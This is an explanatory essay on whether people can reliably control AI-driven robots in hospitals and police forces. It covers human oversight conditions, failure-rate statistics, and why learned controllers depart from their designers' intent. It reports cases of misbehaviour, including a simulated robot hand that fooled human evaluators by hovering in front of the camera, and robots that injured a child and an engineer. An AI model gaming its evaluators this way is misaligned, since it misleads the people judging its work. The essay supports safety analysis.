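# Whether humans can reliably control AI-powered robots in public institutions

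## Robots in public institutions and the argument that they cannot be reliably controlled

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023), a survey, adopts this "sense-think-act" definition for its breadth, while acknowledging that scholars still dispute what counts as a robot. The definition covers remotely piloted drones, surgical systems and self-driving cars. Public institutions need a definition this broad because a hospital may own a wheeled cabinet that carries heart monitors, a police force may own a four-legged machine with cameras, and a university may own a robot that patrols its grounds.

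For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote robots' decision rules by hand. Training on data now produces more and more of their decision-making. Researchers often call the result physical AI, which *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world "through continuous feedback". Each movement changes the next sensor readings, and the robot bases its next decision on those readings, so a small error can grow before anyone has looked at it. This raises the worry that nobody, including the specialists who build them, can reliably control such machines.

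### One hospital delivery

Moxi is a delivery robot from the Texas company Diligent Robotics. It is four feet tall and weighs 300 pounds, according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*, and it has a wheeled base, an arm and a set of drawers. UT Southwestern's *A fresh face with a different kind of "moxie"* describes two of them at a university hospital in Texas, where they mainly carry telemetry boxes, the portable monitors that track a patient's heart.

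Nurses request a delivery at a kiosk on the ward. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, they call or text instead, and the robot replies within five minutes with an estimated time of arrival. When Moxi arrives, a nurse puts the box in one of its three locked drawers and sends it off. It travels the corridors and rides the elevators without an escort. A staff member opens the drawer at the destination; patients and visitors cannot open it. In their first three months, the two robots made 6,463 deliveries in 2,859 hours, or about 27 minutes each.

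Much of this needs no learning. The order system, the drawer locks and the stock phrase that announces a pickup are conventional software, or easily could be. The map of the building is a mixed case. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a summary of a Wired report, describes a robot that spends its first weeks in a new hospital learning the layout, including the elevators and room numbers, but this learning amounts to storing facts about one building.

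AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, helped Diligent train a vision-language-action model for its robot Moxi, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Its tasks include finding an elevator, pressing the right button and getting off at the right floor. Where a hospital asks for Moxi to handle objects, this also involves learning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals* that her staff taught the robot each supply room separately, using visual cues to fix the position of the bins. The robot then learned how to grip each category of object and which sensor readings mark a successful grip, so that it could retry after a failure.

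People are still involved at the start and end of each Moxi delivery, though nurses may soon not need to request one. Thomaz told WHYY, in *'I'm mesmerized'*, that she wanted the electronic health record to trigger deliveries without a nurse's request, and AWS now says that Moxi brings equipment to a cardiac patient's room automatically on admission. People also deal with whatever the robot cannot. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) reports that Diligent began rolling out a second version in August 2026 and promises that it "can resolve more situations independently", which implies that a person still has to help in some situations.

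That second version changes after delivery. Diligent collects recordings from working robots on its cloud servers, uses them to refine a world model (a learned model of how the surroundings behave), and sends the improved model back to the robots. A hospital that tests its Moxi thoroughly may therefore be running a different controller a month later.

### Four ways to control a robot

The oldest arrangement is remote driving. Police bomb-disposal robots mostly work this way, as do the drones that Chula Vista, California, has launched from the roof of its police headquarters since 2018. Operators in a control room fly the drones to emergencies and pass what they see to officers on the ground. By 2023 the drones had answered more than 16,000 calls. Software can still do some of the work. Isaacs and colleagues mention robots that avoid a collision when the driver steers toward an obstacle, and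 others that help with gripping.

In hand-written control, engineers write the rules that turn sensor readings into movements, such as following a set route, slowing down when something comes within two metres, and stopping at half a metre. A drone that patrols a pre-set route is controlled almost entirely this way. The rules may be bad or incomplete, but an engineer can read them and can usually find the one that caused a mishap.

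A learned controller has no such list. Engineers collect examples, often recordings of people steering a robot through a task, and a training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the controller's outputs resemble the examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the specification sheet for a small vision-language-action model, describes a system that takes in text, camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints, and puts out numbers that stand for movements. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that engineers can retrain this model for an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples.

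In the newest arrangement, a second AI model directs the one that moves the robot, as in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July 2026. Its vision-language-action model can carry out a single instruction by itself. When asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, it walked a humanoid robot to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps and set it down in the right place. For jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") takes charge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) specifies that this model accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move the robot directly and works by issuing commands.

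Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain how the reasoning model directs a robot's other software. A developer registers the vision-language-action model, or the robot's navigation software, as a "tool" that the reasoning model can call. The reasoning model splits the job into steps, calls a tool for the first step, and follows the video feed to decide whether to move on or order another attempt. That decision depends on how accurately it reads the video. When Hansen and Xu had it sort video frames into five bands of progress, from barely begun to nearly done, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It was better at identifying the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. They also tested a setup in which the AI gave the orders and a person carried them out by operating the robot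 remotely.

A walking robot can have a further layer of control beneath the vision-language-action model. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting an on-device Gemini Robotics model to humanoids, describes a design in which the vision-language-action model sets target angles for the arms and hands, plus a speed and a heading for the legs. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, turns those targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The vision-language-action model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and does not plan again until the robot has carried it out. An office worker's spoken request could pass through three trained models before a motor turns. Google DeepMind advises its customers not to rely on the vision-language-action model alone for safety. In its specification sheet, the company recommends a reasoning model to judge whether a task is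 safe, low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free motion, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. These hardware-specific mechanisms are protective functions that operate separately from the AI and slow or stop the robot when it crosses a limit.

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor to Gemini Robotics 2 with a more capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the reasoning model still followed the workflow while the new model moved the arms and hands. The humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them in order with a success rate of 96%, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

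How a robot's controller was developed and how closely a person supervises the robot are separate matters, but public debate tends to confuse them. Isaacs and colleagues place police robots on a scale of human supervision. At one end, a person drives the robot. In the middle, an operator sends it somewhere, follows its progress and overrides it if necessary. At the other end, the robot receives a general goal and patrols unsupervised. The same robot can operate in all of these ways on different days. An unsupervised patrol robot may run entirely on hand-written rules, while a person may stand beside a robot with a learned controller, ready to press the stop button.

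Institutions today rely mostly on older forms of control. Parada writes that most robots of any kind still follow a fixed program or a remote driver, and the police machines in the 2023 survey largely fit that description. Some hospitals already use learned control, and Moxi works in more than 25 of them. The combination of a reasoning model and a vision-language-action model has not reached that level of use. Google DeepMind offered the vision-language-action model only to early-access partners when it announced Gemini Robotics 2, and its showcase since then has been a car plant. Any developer can use the reasoning model, however, and Hansen and Xu demonstrated it on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which fetched a snack on a spoken command. The New York and Los Angeles police departments already own Spots, so they would not have to buy a new robot to connect one to such a model,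 though nothing suggests that either has done so.

### Who is involved

The specialists who build a robot seldom work for one firm. Diligent, which designs Moxi, has been owned since January 2026 by Serve Robotics, a maker of pavement delivery robots. The first Moxi rides on a base from Fetch Robotics. Zebra Technologies bought Fetch in 2021, and the successor business went to Skild AI in April 2026. The early models had an arm from Kinova and a gripper from Robotiq. Nvidia supplies the onboard computer and the simulation software, and the training runs on Amazon's servers. Probably no single person at any of these firms understands the whole machine.

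The institution is the public body that uses the robot, such as a hospital, police force, airport or school. It decides where the robot goes and what it does there, but usually cannot inspect the controller.

A supervisor is a person assigned to watch the robot, on site or remotely, and to intervene when needed. The nurse who loads Moxi's drawer is not a supervisor, because she then goes back to her patients. The robot is meant to free her to do that.

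Bystanders meet the robot without having chosen to. Diligent designed Moxi's eyes and sounds for nurses and doctors because it expected the robot to deal mainly with them. Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum that within weeks of the first trial, patients and the general public were interacting with Moxi far more than the company had foreseen. Whole families came at the weekend to see the robot on a grandmother's ward. On one covered walkway in Houston, people wanting selfies could delay it for 10 or 15 minutes. These encounters were friendly, but the bystanders had no training with the robot, and some were ill.

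### The argument

The case against reliable control has four premises.

1. Robots sometimes depart from their designers' intentions.
2. Makers cannot foresee when this will happen.
3. Institutions cannot count on supervisors to catch it in time.
4. Stopping or overriding the robot does not always restore safety.

Therefore, human control of these robots is not reliable.

A hypothetical incident with a hospital robot shows how the parts of the argument fit together. The designers wanted the robot to move quickly and carefully, but its trained controller takes one corner too close to a man on crutches. The maker could have retrained the controller or closed the route if it had known where and under what circumstances this would happen. A supervisor watching several video feeds might notice a second too late. If the supervisor does stop the robot, the 300-pound machine may block a doorway that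 an emergency team needs.

The fourth premise matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. The first premise creates the problem, and the other three in turn rule out prevention, detection and halting as solutions. Detection is useless unless halting works, so anyone who argues that supervisors can provide reliable control has to refute both the third premise and the fourth. But the third premise covers only people, so it does not rule out automatic protection. A bumper that cuts the motors on contact needs no supervisor, and its designer need not have foreseen why the robot would hit something. If such protection detected every dangerous movement early enough, and if stopping always made the robot safe, control could be reliable even with the first three premises true.

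Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a standard for how reliable control must be. "Sometimes" and "not always" are true even if a thing happens once in a million trips. Whether control is reliable depends on how often the failures coincide and what they do to people. UT Southwestern's two robots were making more than 500 deliveries a week, or about 26,000 a year. Suppose, using invented rates, that one trip in a thousand departs from what the designers intended, or 26 a year. If supervisors catch half of them, and stopping the robot makes all but one of those safe, 14 remain. Fourteen collisions with patients would end the programme, while 14 heart monitors left at the wrong desk would annoy the nurses. The car plant's 96% success rate would mean about 20 failed deliveries a week at the same hospital, but it would not show whether any of them hurt someone.

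## What reliable control means and what would show it

A standard for reliable control must specify what counts as control and how often it may fail. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) borrow a definition from management research, which describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They use the word only for what people do before or during a machine's operation to prevent failures. Under this definition, an engineer who builds a speed limit into a robot controls it, and so does an operator who steers it.

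Oversight covers setting policy and reviewing what has already happened. A hospital committee oversees a robot when it reads the incident log every month and takes the robot off a ward. The committee can prevent next month's collision only if somebody changes the robot or its route, so preventive oversight depends on control. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for control and oversight together. A supervisor in the everyday sense, who watches a particular robot, has some control only if she has a working stop button and enough time to press it.

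Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight differently in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They include real-time monitoring and intervention, as well as the slower work of developers who look for declining performance and compliance officers who enforce rules. The disagreement matters to anyone drafting a contract, because a clause requiring "human oversight" could mean someone who can stop the robot or someone who handles compliance paperwork.

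*The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) defines a robot as autonomous at a task if, once switched on, it carries out the task without further human intervention. By this definition, a thermostat is autonomous. The definition applies to tasks rather than whole machines, so Moxi is autonomous when it travels down a corridor, even though it needs a person at its drawer. People can still control an autonomous machine. Engineers control a fuel-injection pump well, although it works too fast for anyone to supervise, because they know the system and get enough feedback from it. Manheim and Homewood argue that this kind of control stops working when the surroundings change or the range of possible actions is open, because engineers cannot then specify every limit in advance and a person has to judge as events unfold.

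*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robot safety, separates reliability, the continuous and correct delivery of a service, from safety, keeping risk within acceptable bounds. Under its classification of test results, a robot that gives up on delivering a heart monitor and parks by the wall has failed safely. One that delivers the monitor on time after squeezing past a man on crutches has succeeded unsafely, though a count of completed deliveries would include it as a success.

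Control is different from safety. A foam-covered cleaning robot that wandered around an airport lounge at random and ignored every command would be safe, because it would be too light and soft to hurt anyone, but nobody would control it. A police robot that went exactly where its driver steered it would be under perfect control, even if the driver steered it into a demonstrator and broke the demonstrator's leg. An obedient robot could also injure someone without any malice, if a dispatcher sent it at full speed down a corridor that she wrongly believed to be empty.

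A clean safety record is therefore poor evidence of control. To find out whether people control a robot, somebody has to change the order or press the button and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. Control is reliable for a specified task and place if the robot responds to the orders and limits set by the people responsible, and if its failures to do so cause hazardous events less often than a rate fixed beforehand. A hazardous event is one in which the robot could injure someone, whether or not it does.

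### People in, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature describes a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the machine waits for their approval before acting, and on the loop if it acts unless they override it. People are out of the loop if the machine pursues goals they set earlier. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale for weapons, adapted from Noel Sharkey, which ranges from a human selecting every target to a program that needs no human involvement after activation.

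The terms describe individual decisions better than whole robots. A campus patrol robot might need an officer's approval before it calls a patrol car, let a control room override its route, and steer around lamp posts without human input.

The terms also don't specify how much attention a person has to pay. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two surgical robots at the same level of autonomy, where the surgeon assigns a task, watches with her hands free and can override the robot. ROBODOC mills bone according to a plan made before the operation. STAR, an experimental machine, has stitched the intestines of pigs. Soft tissue, unlike bone, moves with breathing and blood flow, so the surgeon who watches STAR has to check more often and has more to judge each time.

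A person in the loop may also contribute nothing. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which someone's whole job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, which makes an automated process look supervised. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human presence guarantees little when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

### Meaningful human control

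The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from dissatisfaction with token human involvement. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats liked the phrase but never agreed on a definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave a philosophical account of such control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors may see that a neighbour in the street needs help, but the mechanism that governs his behaviour does not respond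 to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism to include the machines through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call one of these conditions tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A hospital robot could fail in the same way if it had learned to slow down for gowns because every patient in its training recordings wore one. It would pass a test on the ward but fail at the main entrance, where patients arrive in coats.

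The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a hospital if an engineer at the robot's manufacturer knows that the gripper slips on wet packaging, but the manager responsible for the ward has never heard of the problem.

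*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts the philosophical account of control with that of classical engineering, where control is a causal link between an operator and a machine. On the philosophical account, a robot can be under meaningful control when nobody is operating it, and a person steering it can still lack that control. Changing a robot's surroundings can also help keep it under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could do this for an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a service corridor could help keep a hospital robot under control if it copes badly with crowds.

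A system can be under meaningful human control and still be used to do harm. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has such control, and so does a driver who steers a robot into a demonstrator. The account also leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to. A police force may want its patrol robot to linger beside people who sleep in a station, and those people may not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a threshold for how responsive a system must be, and they would set it higher in healthcare than in a shop, but their account does not give a number. Their conditions are useful for finding gaps in a chain of responsibility, but a hospital cannot use them to decide whether one failure in a thousand trips is too many.

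### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) turns similar philosophy into requirements for a human supervisor. She must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control her own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. If any of these is missing, her oversight is ineffective. Even a willing and alert supervisor needs her employer and the robot's maker to give her understanding, information, authority and time.

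An institution can measure most of these. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers human review of AI models' software work, pairs each condition for a useful review with an indicator. The table adapts these pairs to a hospital robot.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She knows what the robot does badly and what each intervention will do | Stage faults and count how many she catches |
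| Information | The robot's position, state and next move reach her while they still matter | Look for gaps in the records of past decisions |
| Authority | She may stop the robot without asking anyone, and the button works | Hold drills and time the halt |
| Time | Harm is further away than her slowest likely response | Compare her measured response time with the time available |

Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cue is available to the supervisor, whether she notices it, and whether she reads it correctly. A failure can occur at any of these steps. If a camera feed shows the robot's path but leaves out the side corridor, cues in that corridor are not available to her. A warning in small grey type may be available but go unnoticed.

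A supervisor can appear to have authority without having it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives the example of a stop button that does not work. Having no real choice also changes how people see their own role. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

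Of the conditions for reliable control, time is the easiest to calculate. A robot moving at one metre per second reaches a patient two metres away in two seconds. In that time, the video has to reach the supervisor, the supervisor has to notice the danger and decide what to do, the command has to travel back, and the brakes have to stop the robot. For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves many collisions and losses of balance to automatic protection and reserves people for ambiguous situations that allow them time to think.

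One warning sign that can be spotted without an experiment is that the person who checks a machine never overrides it, even though engineers know it makes mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that in this case nobody is reviewing the machine.

### Hazardous events per hour

Injuries are so rare that a hospital could go years without one, so it would learn more by counting hazardous events, which include near misses. Dividing the count by operating hours allows comparison between robots with different jobs. At the pace of UT Southwestern's two Moxi robots, one hazardous event per thousand trips would mean about one every 442 hours.

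Engineers already use hourly failure rates for safety functions. ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts these functions into five performance levels, from a to e. The safety-equipment maker IDEC stresses that a level describes a whole safety function, not its separate parts. The sensor maker Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the limits for each level from the 2006 edition, which the table restates as hours per failure.

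| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to 333,000 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million to 100 million |

ISO's 2023 edition keeps the performance levels. According to a commentary by DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the revision renamed the measure from "probability of dangerous failure per hour" to "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour" without any technical change.

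ISO 13482 covers robots that work among people, including the conditions under which they may touch someone. A new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is due to replace the 2014 one and was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It adds material on functional safety, the branch of engineering that the performance levels belong to. It excludes industrial and medical applications, so it would cover an airport guide robot but not a surgical robot.

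A performance level rates a safety function, not the whole robot. A contact bumper with level d should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, but the robot may still drive into people every week with the bumper working as designed each time. Makers mostly calculate these levels from the expected lifetimes of components, the design of the circuit, the share of its own faults that the circuit detects, and the chance that one cause disables several parts together. This works for switches and relays, which wear out in known ways. A learned controller has no comparable list of parts with known lifetimes, so its hours of actual operation are much more important.

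### The rule of three

A robot that has worked for T hours without a hazardous event may still have a true event rate above zero, because a robot that causes one event every thousand hours will often get through a hundred hours without any. Statistical methods can give the highest rate that is still plausible after T hours without an event.

Assume that events occur independently and at a constant average rate, written λ (lambda), per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

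e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

The rule of three says that after T hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/T per hour. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no events in T hours would be less than 5%. The true rate could also be far lower, so the bound should not be read as an estimate of it.

Showing a rate below one per million hours therefore takes about 3 million event-free hours. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a hundred robots would need 3.4 years. Hospital robots do not run day and night, so at the pace of the two in Texas, a hundred would need a little over five years.

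| Rate to rule out | Event-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |

Short trials can exclude only high rates of hazardous events. If nothing hazardous happened in a trial of 327.8 hours, the length of one care-centre deployment, the result would exclude only rates above about one event per 109 hours. A robot at that limit, working eight hours a day, would cause a hazardous event about every two weeks. Research tests are often shorter still. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a vision-language-action model, measures reliability by how long the robot works without human help, typically in one-hour runs. One hour without an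 intervention excludes only rates above three interventions per hour. Interventions also include every task that takes too long, so the measure reflects how often a robot gets stuck more than how often it endangers people.

If one event occurs, the bound rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, and the hundred robots need 5.4 years instead of 3.4.

The same reasoning applies to tests of the stop command, counted in attempts instead of hours. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act unattended, gives the exact formula for the number of flawless trials needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a stop command fails less than once in a hundred attempts takes 299 successful stops in a row, and showing that it fails less than once in a thousand takes 2,995. A hospital could run a few hundred such tests in a week, so this half of the evidence for control is much easier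 to gather than the other.

All these figures are minimums, because they assume that each hour or attempt is independent. A hundred robots with the same learned controller share its flaws, and a thousand night-time hours in an empty corridor reveal little about how a robot will behave during visiting time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that if a person was catching the bad cases, a run without failures may be evidence about that person and not about the machine. A hospital that goes a year without incidents under a supervisor has tested the robot and the supervisor together, so it can't assume the record will hold if it removes the supervisor.

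Hazardous events can still happen when robots meet the target. At exactly one hazardous event per million hours, a hundred robots running day and night would together have a 58% chance of at least one in a year.

### After a software update

The rule of three applies to one controller in one set of conditions. An update that changes the controller's behaviour can also change its failure rate, so hours recorded with the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that there is reason to think the new one is no worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests can support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software that the claim is about.

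On that view, every such update restarts the count of operating hours. A hundred robots running day and night log about 73,000 hours in a month. If their maker changed the controller monthly, no version's own record could show that it causes fewer than about one hazardous event per 24,000 hours, however many years the fleet ran. This is a practical problem for Moxi, whose maker sends revised models to robots already at work.

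*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a way to reuse some of the old evidence, since discarding all of it seems wasteful. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city all winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because it has fewer rainy and dark hours. The method takes the most pessimistic set of prior beliefs consistent with that judgement and computes how much confidence the combined record supports. Here, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 in summer.

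That exchange rate depends on the numbers Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose, and it applies to a car whose software stays the same. They leave updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to assess, because weather records can support the belief that summer is milder, but a retrained controller may do better on average and still do worse at one particular corner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore says that a better average score is not enough to justify releasing an update, and calls for analyzing what each change could affect and then testing for those effects.

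Some evidence gathered before an update still applies afterward. If the update only changes a recorded greeting, the driving record remains valid. A bumper that works separately from the AI is as dependable as before, though the new controller may trigger it more often. Makers can also reduce the operating hours they need by adding evidence from other sources, provided that evidence is sound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, combines the operating record with prior evidence, such as checks on the vehicle's safety subsystems, and can allow for a few failures.

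### The human worker as the standard

One objection to any fixed target is that a robot should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the job, such as a hospital porter moving heart monitors, who also bumps into people. If porters cause a hazardous event every 10,000 hours, a robot that causes one every 50,000 hours prevents four out of five. A hospital that keeps using porters until a robot achieves one per million hours would then expose patients to more danger. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a version of this argument in which there may even be a duty to replace people wherever machines protect others better. They cite experiments in which STAR outperformed expert surgeons on several measures of stitching, though the experiments were done in pigs.

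Regulators already make such comparisons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite transport safety, where a new system may have to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration's test of "substantial equivalence". A comparative standard can also be far easier to meet. To show that it was no worse than those hypothetical porters, a fleet of a hundred robots would need 30,000 event-free hours in total. That would take less than two weeks, instead of 3.4 years.

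The objection is strong against an arbitrary target, but a number is still needed, because somebody has to measure how safe the porters are. Hospitals that log every robot stop are unlikely to log every trolley that brushes a visitor, so comparing the two records will make the robot look worse than it is. The jobs may differ too. A porter who finds a patient on the floor calls for help, but if a robot just steers around her, its failure to help isn't counted as a hazardous event. The porter is also not the only alternative, since the same robot might be much safer at half the speed.

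Human and robot errors are also distributed differently. Porters make mistakes one at a time, and a careless porter can be retrained or moved. A flaw in a shared controller is present in every robot that runs it, and an update can introduce it everywhere overnight. A team of porters and a fleet of robots could therefore have the same average error rate but very different numbers of errors in their worst weeks.

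The rate at which human staff cause harm is a sensible starting point for setting the target, with a margin for shared failures and missing records. But that rate can settle only how much danger to accept. A hospital can tell its porters to keep out of the east corridor from noon and expect them to comply. If a robot hits fewer people than the porters do but still enters that corridor at 12:05, it is safer than they are but less under the hospital's control.

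## Why robots do things their designers did not intend

The worry that machines will do things their designers did not intend is older than almost any working robot. In May 1960, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener disputed the belief that a machine can never go beyond its makers because it contains only what they put there. One of his examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote it.

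Wiener worried partly about speed. The people in charge of a fast machine may understand its mistake only after the damage is done, just as a driver who notices a wall too late hits it before the brakes take hold. If they can't step in once the machine has started, Wiener argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He pointed to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. He also imagined a military machine trained on war games. If the scoring differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score even though the nation was destroyed.

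In *Science* that September, Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Programs might one day change their own rules, and machines might design better machines, but only after someone had told them how.

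Samuel's point holds for learned controllers. If a hospital robot takes a corner too close to a man on crutches, the cause lies in the recordings, the training program and the building, all of which people chose, and not in any wish of the robot to frighten him. Researchers can sometimes find the cause. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, Agia (2026) uses a statistical technique called influence functions to trace a robot's successes and failures to the training demonstrations that contributed most to them.

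Samuel's sentence is true as a statement about causes, because engineers "put in" the examples and the controller's behaviour follows from them. But engineers do not write the rule that the controller ends up following, so a learned controller can run exactly as its makers built it and still do something that none of them wanted or expected. Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this, because nothing has broken.

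Wiener saw that danger, but he located it in the purpose people give the machine. Many learned controllers are given no stated purpose and are trained only on recordings of people doing the job, so they can learn something their designers did not want. His condition about speed also matters more for some robots than for others. A cleaner can walk over to a floor-washing robot that is in the way and drive it somewhere else, but the humanoid in *CLIFT* could hit someone with an arm in the 1.6 seconds before it plans again.

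### From intention to behaviour

Designers first turn what they want into a specification made up of written rules, goals or training examples. They then use it to program or train a controller. Finally, the controller runs in a particular building, among whoever is there. Any of these steps can cause an unwanted movement, even when no part is faulty.

The simplest reason is that a robot's instructions leave something out. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a dancing humanoid robot that hit a child in the face with its arm at a shopping mall in Shaanxi, China, and carried on with its routine. The summary attributes the injury to a failure to detect the child. A dance routine like this is essentially a timed sequence of joint positions. Unless someone adds a condition, such as holding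 the arm still when anything comes within reach, a robot can perform the routine exactly as programmed and still be unsafe near a crowd. It is unclear from the summary whether this robot had such a condition but poor sensors, or no condition at all.

Robots can also behave in unintended ways when designers train them on a measurable substitute for the real goal. *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and the training program rewarded the behavior they seemed to prefer. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which earned rewards because it looked like grasping on video. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

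A physical robot may have shown a similar gap in December 2025. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), another AI-generated summary, reports that a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. If the goal was only to match the movements, an accurate copy of a kick would have scored well wherever the engineer was standing.

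A controller can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, at the self-driving car company Waymo, described such a case in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). They trained a driving controller on 30 million examples of human driving, and its inputs included the car's own recent motion. In the recordings, a driver approaching a stop sign has usually begun to slow down already, so the controller could match the driver by continuing the car's recent motion, without using the sign at all. When the controller itself drives, nobody has started braking, so the car would go straight past the sign. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the controller to rely on what was in the road.

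Small mistakes by a learned controller can also compound. If a robot drifts slightly from the path its human teachers took, its camera shows it views that the recordings of their demonstrations hardly cover, so its next movement is likely to be worse and it drifts further. Agia names compounding errors and distribution shift as problems that undermine learned robots in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it meets in use. It can happen without anyone changing the robot, though how often it leads to failure has to be measured.

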